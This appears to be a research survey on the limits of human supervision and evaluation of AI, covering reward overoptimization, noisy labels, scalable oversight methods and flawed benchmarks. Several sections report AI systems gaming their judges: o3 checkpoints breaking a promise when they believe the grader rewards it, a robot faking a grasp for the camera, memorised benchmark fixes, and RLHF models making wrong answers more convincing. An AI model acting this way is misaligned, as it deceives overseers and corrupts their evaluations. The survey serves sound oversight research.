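This is a good argument about rewards, but it doesn't apply to pretraining. A model learns to predict text whether or not anyone approves of what the text contains. From a table of tide heights, it can learn a pattern that every oceanographer would have called implausible.

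The argument does not apply to generalization from weak labels, for a different reason. The supervisor labels a fixed set of examples, so the student is exposed only to the errors in those labels. It can also stop training before it learns them, so its earlier knowledge may prevail. Reward training keeps producing new outputs, scoring them and moving the model towards the ones that score best. This selects for the judge's errors, because an overrated answer scores as well as a good one. RLHF combines the two kinds of training. Its reward model, which predicts the raters' verdicts, is itself a student and might surpass them, but predicting preferences was the task on which Burns's students recovered the least of the performance lost to weak labels.

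Human labels can also train a model to produce better work than its raters do, because judging work is easier than producing it. Suppose a model writes 100 drafts whose quality follows a bell curve centred on the rater's own standard. If the rater can reliably pick out the best draft, it will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above that standard, and training can make such drafts routine. The ceiling is the point at which the rater can no longer tell which draft is better. So Silver and Sutton are right that a model can't discover strategies its rater "underappreciates". But their later claim that agents trained on human data "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge" doesn't follow, since a chess player who had never thought of a sacrifice may still see at once that it wins.

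Measured outcomes lift this limit, but people still have to decide which outcomes count. Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that turns a request such as "improve my fitness" into a combination of heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and adjusts the combination according to how satisfied the user is. If the user is satisfied with the wrong things, these adjustments would make the reward function worse.

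### Pushing a reward too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had measured one effect of optimizing against an imperfect judge well before that essay, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the human judge. They had it compare pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

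At first both scores rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the small model's score kept climbing. For the simplest method, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one that scores highest, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized model's choices have moved from the original's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty above.) The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and optimizing further makes the answers worse by the judge's standard. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Above that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and a smaller gap between the two models.

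Random error can't explain the fall. Suppose the learned score is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with a learned score of $s$, the true score averages

$$E[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

This value is less than $s$, so the answers are worse than $s$ indicates, but it still rises with $s$. Because the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise did not have the form assumed here or the reward model had errors that optimization could exploit.

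In this experiment the gold model's scores are the truth by definition, so the decline comes from errors in copying the judge, whereas Silver and Sutton's ceiling comes from the judge's own errors. In practice the two kinds of error add up, because a chatbot's reward model is an imperfect copy of imperfect raters. Training directly on preferences, without a reward model, doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) evaluates such methods using GPT-4's judgments and finds that a formula Gao's team had fitted to reinforcement learning describes them well too.

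Gao's team found no clean rule for how the result depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the average gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among possible answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. With few comparisons, moving the model further from its starting point achieves nothing useful. They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted closely.

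The square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly, so doubling the gain that 1,000 relevant comparisons allow would take about eight trillion comparisons. This is a kind of ceiling, but it comes from the number of judgements rather than the annotators' ignorance. Random mistakes by annotators don't change the form of the rule. The rule doesn't cover mistakes that annotators share, because Aouad and colleagues assume that an annotator is always more likely to prefer the better answer.

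### Learning the judge instead of the task

A model might also come to treat the judge's approval as the goal. As long as the judge rewards the right things, nobody could tell from the model's behaviour, and training would not correct it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for this by changing what a model believes its grader wants and checking whether its behaviour follows.

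*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by using a restricted tool it had promised a supervisor not to use.

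| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On tests of coding style, the trend appeared mainly when the grader was one of the two parties, and the gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership. This suggests that later versions don't simply follow any authority more closely. The team also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to flatter the user, the grader or the leadership. At least on short coding tasks, the gap was largest for the authority each model had been trained to flatter.

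The promise-breaking result comes from about 300 trials per condition, and the documents seem to have made the earlier version more honest whichever party they favoured. The graders in the documents were also automated, so this is evidence about training on verdicts in general rather than on human labels. Still, it supplies a step missing from Silver and Sutton's argument. Both copies of the late version started with the same abilities and could have acted honestly, but whether they did depended heavily on what they believed would score well. A model like that will give the wrong answer when it believes a mistaken judge would reward it, even if it knows the right one.

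### What a model knows and what it reports

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, describes a thought experiment about the gap between knowing and reporting. An AI guards a diamond by predicting what the room's cameras will show and choosing actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some actions would keep the diamond in place, while others would let a thief take it and feed the cameras a false picture. To predict the footage well, the AI has to keep track of which is happening, so in some sense it "knows" when the diamond has gone.

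People would like to ask the AI what happened, so they train a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions using the AI's internal model. They label its answers on simple scenes where they are sure what happened. At least two reporters fit these labels perfectly. One, the direct translator, reports what the AI has represented about the diamond. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that instead. The two agree on every scene that people can label correctly, but give different answers when the footage is misleading.

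More labels of the same kind don't help, and mistakes in them make the problem worse. If people always label scenes with what they believe, some labels will be wrong whenever their beliefs are. The human simulator then makes no errors on the training data, while the direct translator is marked wrong each time it correctly contradicts a mistaken label. Training that fits the labels as closely as possible would therefore favour the simulator.

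One group of proposals that received honourable mentions in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds that produce identical footage, though the diamond is safe in only one of them. A human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds, so the proposals reward a reporter for answering differently. But a reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

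The diamond's guard is hypothetical, but Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version of the worry on real language models. They added a sentence to each question giving the weak supervisor's answer, so that the student could imitate its supervisor by copying a word. The share of the performance gap the student recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. When training included the term that rewards confident disagreement, the share fell from about 80% to under 5%. The student still had the same knowledge but mostly stopped using it. Burns's team expects future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, because so much of their training data is human writing. If so, experiments that use small models in place of people may make weak supervision look more effective than it will be with human supervisors.

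### Where the two ceilings meet

The test for whether a reviewer can tell right from wrong was whether they reject wrong answers more often than right ones. Call the difference

$$\Delta = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{reject} \mid \text{right})$$

If the reviewer's verdicts serve as the reward, with one point for an accepted answer and none for a rejected one, a right answer earns $\Delta$ more on average than a wrong one. $\Delta$ determines both whether people can catch errors on a given kind of question and whether their verdicts push the model toward right or wrong answers.

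| $\Delta$ | A reviewer checking one answer | A model training on many verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | Does better than chance | Moves towards right answers |
| Zero | Does no better than chance | Gets no push either way |
| Below zero | Does worse than chance | Moves towards wrong answers |

The two ceilings coincide on questions where $\Delta$ is zero or less and the verdicts are the model's only source of information about the answer. Reviewers who can't check the answers to these questions can't teach them to the model either. Both conditions must hold. If the model learned the right answer in pretraining and $\Delta$ is zero, the verdicts don't change that answer, and the model keeps giving correct answers that its reviewers can't confirm. If $\Delta$ is negative instead, training pushes the model away from the answer it learned, and enough training will change what it says.

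Even when $\Delta$ is positive, the two limits can be far apart. A reviewer who rejects 55% of wrong answers and 45% of right ones is little use for checking any single answer. But the difference between these rates shows clearly over many thousands of verdicts, and a model trained on those verdicts could be right nearly every time.

### Asking the patient

When human judgement limits what a model can learn, a different label may change that limit. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, usually on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, adds to their pain, or the grade does not reflect a source of pain inside the knee.

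Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested this by training a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee. They developed the network on 25,049 X-ray observations from 2,877 patients and tested it on another 1,295 patients. On a 100-point pain scale, Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Among knees with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Among knees with the same severity score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43%.

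A network that copied the radiologists' grades perfectly would have accounted for only 9% of the racial gap in pain, however many X-rays it was trained on. The images contained information about pain that the grades left out. The team checked that the network wasn't just recognising a patient's race and predicting pain from that, and it predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group. The result also depended on which patients supplied the labels. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse groups.

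The network also learned from the radiologists, by predicting their grades and other findings as a secondary task. Most of the variation in pain remained unexplained, with the network accounting for 16% of it and the grades for 10%. The difference could still matter to patients, because people with worse grades are more likely to get surgery. If doctors replaced the grade with the network's score in a simple rule for who might be eligible for surgery, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11% to 22%.

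According to National Academies slides on the study, every hospital has X-rays paired with radiologists' readings, but X-rays paired with patients' accounts of their pain are much harder to find. Unlike the radiologists' grades, these accounts also left unclear which features of the knee the network had found, although the researchers could map which regions of an image influenced a prediction.

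## What can labels reveal about a model that is better than its labellers?

The researchers could see the knee network's advantage over the radiologists because they could compare both with patients' reports of pain. If they had scored the network against the radiologists' grades, it would have lost points wherever it disagreed with the radiologists, including on knees where it had found a source of pain that they missed. Any model scored against human answers can lose points for being right in the same way. Cunningham found little clear evidence of AI that outperforms people, and gave as one reason that many benchmarks treat human labels as the truth, so nobody would know when computers passed us.

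How accurately a model's true accuracy can be judged from its score depends on the kind of mistakes the labellers make. If the mistakes are random, anyone who knows how common they are can work out the model's true accuracy from its score. If labellers share their mistakes, a perfect model and a poor one can get the same score.

### What a perfect model scores

Take questions with two possible answers. The model is right with probability $a$, each label is right with probability $q$, and their errors are independent. The model matches the label when both are right and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. Its score is therefore

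$$r = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

If labels are right 70% of the time, a perfect model scores 70% against them. A model that is right 90% of the time scores $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 66\%$.

| True accuracy | Score when labels are 70% accurate | Score when labels are 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 95% |
| 90% | 66% | 86% |
| 70% | 58% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

When labelling errors are random, poor labels shrink the differences between models' scores but don't change their ranking. If the labels are 70% accurate, a model that is 10 points more accurate than another scores only 4 points higher. A new labeller from the same pool, who is also right 70% of the time, would score 58%. Labels can therefore show that a model is more accurate than the people who wrote them, because it agrees with their labels more often than they agree with one another.

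Solving the formula for $a$ gives the model's true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{r - (1-q)}{2q - 1}$$

A score of 66% gives $(0.66 - 0.30)/0.40 = 90\%$. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a more general version for reviewers who mark each answer right or wrong and may be better at one than the other. If they accept a share $s$ of right answers and a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones, then

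$$a = \frac{r - \alpha}{s - \alpha}$$

where $r$ is now the share of all answers that they accept. The denominator is $\Delta$ from the previous section, the measure of how well reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones. When it is zero, the reviewers accept the same share of answers however good the model is.

A small $\Delta$ also makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 perfect labels, the margin of error for a model that is right 90% of the time is about 2 percentage points. With the same number of labels that are 70% accurate, it is about 7 points, and reducing it to 2 would take roughly 16 times as many labels.

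The larger difficulty is estimating $q$, the accuracy of the labels. If the labels are 70% accurate but the evaluator believes they are 75% accurate, the formula converts a score of 66% into a model accuracy of 82%, when the correct figure is 90%. If the evaluator believes they are 65% accurate, the formula gives 103%, an impossible result that shows something is wrong. Choi and colleagues note that labelling more of the model's answers doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Someone has to measure the labellers' accuracy, either by checking a sample of their labels against a more reliable source or by getting several labels for each question and assuming that the errors are independent.

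*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, took the first route. One listener checked 197 clips, from which the paper estimates that 97.1% of the test labels were correct. It notes that accuracy much above that figure would mean agreeing with labelling errors. The best model scored 86.1%, so label errors were not yet limiting its score. The listener also made mistakes. On three clips, all seven labellers disagreed with the listener in the same direction, and a second listen showed that the labellers were right.

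Even a perfect estimate of $a$ is only an average. Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time answers 1,000 questions, and the labels are 70% accurate.

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 630 | 270 |
| Model wrong | 70 | 30 |

The model and the labels disagree on 340 questions, and the model is right on 270 of them. Someone who knows both accuracy rates should therefore side with the model whenever they disagree, but will be wrong 70 times without knowing which 70. The model makes another 30 errors on questions where it agrees with the label. Disagreements are the best place to look for the model's errors, since it is wrong in about 21% of them and in about 5% of the agreements. But identifying those errors requires new evidence about the individual questions.

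### When every labeller makes the same mistake

Now suppose all the labellers are wrong on the same 20% of questions. A model that always answers correctly scores 80%, and one that copies the labellers' mistakes scores 100%. Collecting ten more labels per question would change neither score, but it would make the labels look more trustworthy because the labellers never disagree. Anyone who estimated $q$ from their agreement would get 100%, and the formula would then give the wrong accuracy for both models.

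The same data would appear if the labels were right and the first model really were wrong on a fifth of the questions.

| | If the labels are wrong on 20% of questions | If the labels are all right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between labellers | 100% | 100% |
| First model's score | 80% | 80% |
| Second model's score | 100% | 100% |
| First model's true accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| Second model's true accuracy | 80% | 100% |

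An evaluator sees only the top three rows, which are identical in both cases. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring model will choose the second model, and in the first case this discards a perfect model.

Most real labels fall somewhere between fully shared and fully independent errors. If an evaluator knows $q$ but not how far the model's mistakes overlap with the labellers', all that follows for a question with two answers is

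$$|r + q - 1| \;\le\; a \;\le\; 1 - |r - q|$$

If the model scores 66% against labels that are 70% accurate, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 36%, if it repeats every wrong label, to 96%, if it is right every time the label is wrong. The earlier figure of 90% came almost entirely from the assumption that the errors were independent.

Shared errors can hide a superior model, but disagreement among labellers can also make a model look as good as experts when it isn't. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues examined this in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), using the 500 chest X-rays in the CheXpert test set. The majority opinion of five radiologists served as the answer key, and three other radiologists also read each X-ray. Where the five were unanimous, the other three matched the key 95% of the time on average. Where the five split three to two, the other three matched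 it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected from a coin toss.

On the split cases, then, an expert had little room to do better than a model. For spotting medical devices, the radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98 on unanimous cases, and the best models scored more than 0.20 lower. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed findings and false alarms.) On three-to-two cases, the radiologists' score fell to 0.72, while the models averaged about 0.76. Earlier studies that pooled all the cases had reported that models performed at expert level on CheXpert.

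Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement. This deals with questions that divide experts, but mistakes that all the experts share end up among the unanimous cases, where the answer key looks most reliable.

An evaluator also cannot simply correct for a known bias in the labellers. Judges often prefer longer answers, for example, and a statistical correction can remove the effect of length from their verdicts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested such a correction on language models acting as judges. It helped on a dataset where length was unrelated to quality. On Nectar, where the reference ranking itself rewarded detail, the method identified 52% of the top two answers with the correction, down from 58% without it. An evaluator may be unable to tell from the verdicts alone whether a judge favours longer answers because length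 is pleasing or because those answers are better.

### Did the student beat its supervisor?

Burns's team knew that their student models had outperformed their weak supervisors because they could score both against true labels. Someone who trains on weak labels because there are no better ones can't make that comparison, but they still have the supervisor's answers, the student's answers and as many unlabelled examples as they like.

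Li and Cai (2026) prove that this isn't enough with a small example in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. Every input has three independent features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The supervisor labels each input $2u + z + v$. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so the best it can learn from these labels is $2u + z$. The truth is either $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ or its negative. Error is the average squared difference from the truth, which here equals the sum of the squared differences between coefficients.

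| | Truth is $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ | Truth is $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | $1.5^2 + 1^2 = 3.25$ | $2.5^2 + 1^2 + 2^2 = 11.25$ |
| Student's error | $1.5^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 = 4.25$ | $2.5^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 = 8.25$ |
| Student's gain | $-1$ | $3$ |

The inputs, the supervisor's labels and the student's answers are the same in both worlds, but the student does worse than its supervisor in the first and better in the second. This is because the student can't use the feature $v$, while the supervisor's use of $v$ is correct in the first world and backwards in the second. Any procedure that uses only the unlabelled data will, in one of the two worlds, be wrong at least half the time about whether the student improved on its supervisor.

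Li and Cai also add a second supervisor, which labels each input $-2u + z - v$. The best mixture for training the student is then five parts of the first supervisor to three of the second in one world, and three to five in the other. Unlabelled data again can't determine which mixture is best.

A small number of clean labels can. Write $g$ for the supervisor's answer, $s$ for the student's and $f$ for the truth. The student's gain is

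$$E[g^2] - E[s^2] - 2E[f(g-s)]$$

We can compute the first two terms without labels, and here they are 6 and 5. The difference $g - s$ is $v$, so the gain is $1 - 2E[fv]$, and the only unknown is whether the truth tends to go up or down with $v$. In this example a single correct label would be enough to determine which, because $f$ and $v$ always have the same sign in the first world and opposite signs in the second.

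Realistic cases take more labels. The number rises with the noise in the clean labels and with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many. It also depends on how many separate facts are missing. In Li and Cai's simulations, getting every comparison in a set right nine times out of ten took about 100 clean labels when all the comparisons depended on the same missing fact, regardless of the size of the set. It took 749 when the set had 256 comparisons that depended on independent facts.

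These results hold for squared error and for a linear student that learns from every supervisor in the same way, such as a simple predictor trained on top of a fixed network. They don't cover ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the network, and all the experiments use synthetic data. The label counts may therefore not carry over to language models. The impossibility result is more robust, since one counterexample in a simple setting is enough to rule out a test that always works without clean labels. But someone who knows exactly how the supervisors learned, or knows a limit on how far the truth can be from some reference, can sometimes determine the sign of the gain without clean labels.

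Here, "clean" labels may contain errors, but the errors must average out to zero on each kind of input. Labellers who share a mistake can't supply such labels.

### Can another model supply the missing labels?

Many evaluators now have a second language model mark the answers and use a few human labels to correct for its errors. Choi and colleagues worked out when this saves human effort, which again depends on $\Delta$, this time the judge's. A judge that accepts every answer is 90% accurate on a model that is right 90% of the time, but its $\Delta$ is zero and its verdicts carry no information.

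Eight models judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, which gave 56 pairings of a judge with a different model. Only 6 pairings would have saved human labels, even if the judge's own verdicts were free. In the other 50, correcting the judge would have taken at least as many labels as having people check a random sample of answers directly. On a similar test with images, no pairing saved labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it as the judge would have required four times as many human labels as direct checking. The best result came from GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model.

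*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's verdicts can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. Someone evaluating the best model available has no better judge to use, so they still need at least half as many true labels as they would without a judge.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

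People may be able to supply true and useful labels without knowing the answers. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be certain that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* uses such judgements to estimate a model's accuracy.

The method needs multiple-choice questions with $K$ options and a specialist for each option. For each question, the evaluator picks one specialist at random and asks only whether that specialist's option is the answer. A yes gives the question an ordinary label, and a no gives it a label that rules out one wrong option. Because the specialist was chosen at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

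A model that answers correctly never picks the option that was ruled out. A model that answers incorrectly has picked one of the $K-1$ wrong options, so it has a $1/(K-1)$ chance of having picked that one. If $w$ is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy is

$$A = (K-1)\,w - (K-2)$$

Suppose a model picks the ruled-out option on 10% of questions with four options. It should then pick one of the other two wrong options on about 20%, so it is wrong on about 30% of questions and right on about 70%.

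This method partly overcomes the labellers' limits. None of the specialists needs to be able to answer the questions, so the evaluator can measure how much more accurate the model is than any of them, even if the gap is large. The method also identifies some of the model's wrong answers, because any answer that a reliable specialist has ruled out is wrong. When each question has four options, it catches one in three of the wrong answers.

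The price is a larger number of labels. To match the precision of one ordinary label takes

$$1 + \frac{K-2}{A}$$

labels that rule out an option. For four options and a model that is right 70% of the time, that is nearly four. For sixteen options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it is 71.

In tests with GPT-5-nano on questions from US medical licensing exams, estimates of the model's score from 300 ruled-out options averaged 92.7% over three runs, the same as its score when marked against all the true answers. On MMLU-Pro, the estimates averaged 77.0% against a true score of 78.0%, but the three runs varied widely (standard deviation 12 points). Combining ruled-out options with some ordinary labels made the estimates steadier. The estimates were also used to guide an automatic search for better ways to arrange models into problem-solving systems, and the resulting systems beat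 hand-designed ones on three tests.

The researchers simulated the specialists in these tests by generating the ruled-out options from the true answers, so the specialists never made mistakes. Real specialists would, and their mistakes could make the formula underestimate a model's accuracy. Suppose specialists wrongly reject their own option in 10% of the cases where it is the answer. Out of 1,000 questions with four options, about 250 will go to the specialist whose option is correct, and the specialist will wrongly rule it out on 25 of them. On the other 750, the specialist will rule out a wrong option. A perfect model would then pick the ruled-out option on 25 of the 775 questions that have one, and the formula would put its accuracy at about 90%.

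The specialists' errors therefore look like errors by the model, as labellers' errors did with ordinary labels. The researchers point to existing methods for handling noisy or biased labels of this kind, but those also need information about the errors. The method changes the question that people have to answer reliably from "What is the answer?" to "Is it this one?"

### Benchmarks that mark right answers wrong

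Errors in an answer key matter little while models are much worse than the key. As models improve, a growing share of their apparent mistakes are mistakes in the key. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) documented an early case in an image classifier that scored 96.3% on a version of ImageNet where experts had approved multiple labels for many pictures. A panel of five reviewed all 676 of the classifier's apparent mistakes and decided that in 298 of them (44%), the classifier was right, the case was unclear or the key was at fault.

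One picture of unbaked bagels was labelled "dough", and a model had answered "bagel". In another picture, a model had called a yellow car a taxi, though nothing on the car identified it as one. The panel recognized a bridge in the background, worked out the city, and found that taxis there were the same model of car with the same style of licence plate.

On the corrected labels, the classifier's accuracy rose to 97.9%. On 1,000 of the images, which earlier researchers had used to test people, the classifier scored 97.8% and the best person scored 97.4%. The person was still better at recognizing objects, while the classifier was better at recognizing animals and other organisms. The panel judged that most people would find about 40% of the classifier's remaining mistakes obviously wrong, so people could easily catch some errors made by a model that was more accurate overall than the best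 person.

This audit could only raise the classifier's score, because the panel reviewed only pictures where the classifier disagreed with the key. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they never reviewed a wrong label if every model they evaluated gave the same wrong answer. The score counts these shared errors as correct answers.

Correcting labels can also change which system ranks first. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares two automated judges, JEV and GPT-6, on 240 answers from a benchmark of invented information. On the original labels, JEV was right on 210 and GPT-6 on 208. After reviewers corrected 28 labels, JEV was right on 230 and GPT-6 on 236. The researchers caution that the reviewers were members of their own team and chose which answers to audit, so the corrected scores are not an independent measure of either judge. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an error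 in the statement of a sample maths problem. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written but were marked wrong under the answer key.

Software benchmarks use tests instead of written answers, but people write the tests, and the same faults appear. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model's code change counts as correct only if it passes hidden tests taken from the original programmers' fix. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

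OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems (about 82). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't specify. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working solution that used any other name would fail.

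Eighty-two problems are about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that met every requirement in the descriptions, but didn't guess at unstated ones, might score no more than about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

A model could exceed that limit if it had memorised the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce the original fix for at least one problem. On problems with faulty tests, having seen the answer helped a model's score more than being able to work it out, just as copying the labellers' mistakes earned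 the higher score in the two-world example.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an AI-assisted review judged 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks to be broken, and engineers reviewing the same flagged tasks judged 249 to be broken. The best models had scored 80.3%, but even by the lower count only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so those models must have passed some broken ones.

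Some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the share that the AI-assisted review found. Lenient tests inflate scores, and they are harder to notice than tests that reject good work, because nobody has a reason to recheck a pass.

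## What happens when people check work beyond their own ability?

A lenient test passes bad code because its writer didn't think of the case in which the code fails. People who check a model's work directly can miss errors for the same reason, and researchers encountered this problem as soon as they began training capable systems on human judgements.

### A backflip and a false grasp

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train simulated robots to do things that people could recognize but not easily demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed a person two clips of a robot moving, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. This was an early form of RLHF, with a neural network's predictions of the choices serving as the robot's reward. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the predicted rewards added up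 over each clip, the method assumes that the person will prefer clip 1 with probability

$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

It also allows a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated robot called Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences* adds that its staff had also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip. The judges' comparisons had therefore produced a better backflip than the judges managed to specify themselves.

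The same post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. A clip of a backflip shows everything needed to judge it, but the flat image of the robot didn't show how far its hand was from the object. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth, a fix that was possible only because someone had noticed that the hand was empty.

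### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for a similar effect in text and code. They chose two tasks with reliable answer keys. In the first, the model answered reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the second, it wrote Python programs to solve problems from APPS.

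Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests on it. They earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions, from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced each one.

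The team trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about these passages, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. The team rewarded the programming model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

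| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. On the reading task it was close to 50%, so $\Delta$, the rate at which evaluators rejected wrong answers minus the rate at which they rejected right ones, was roughly 1 minus twice their error rate. $\Delta$ fell from about 0.18 to 0.04 with the general reward and from about 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific reward. The negative value means the evaluators would have done better by reversing their verdicts.

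The evaluators tried at least as hard after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on both versions' answers to the reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them. But after RLHF, the model's arguments contradicted themselves less often, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, and its clearer structure made the error easy to locate.

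As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the model on the true answers instead. Its accuracy improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the effect, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The experiment's relevance to ordinary RLHF is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the story, and the model being trained was given only its opening. When they asked GPT-4o to check, it judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. Training on such stories can make a model's answers more convincing but can't teach it to answer correctly.

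Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, using complete stories, a newer model and a prompt that asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study, so it didn't test how evaluators would handle the more accurate model's remaining errors.

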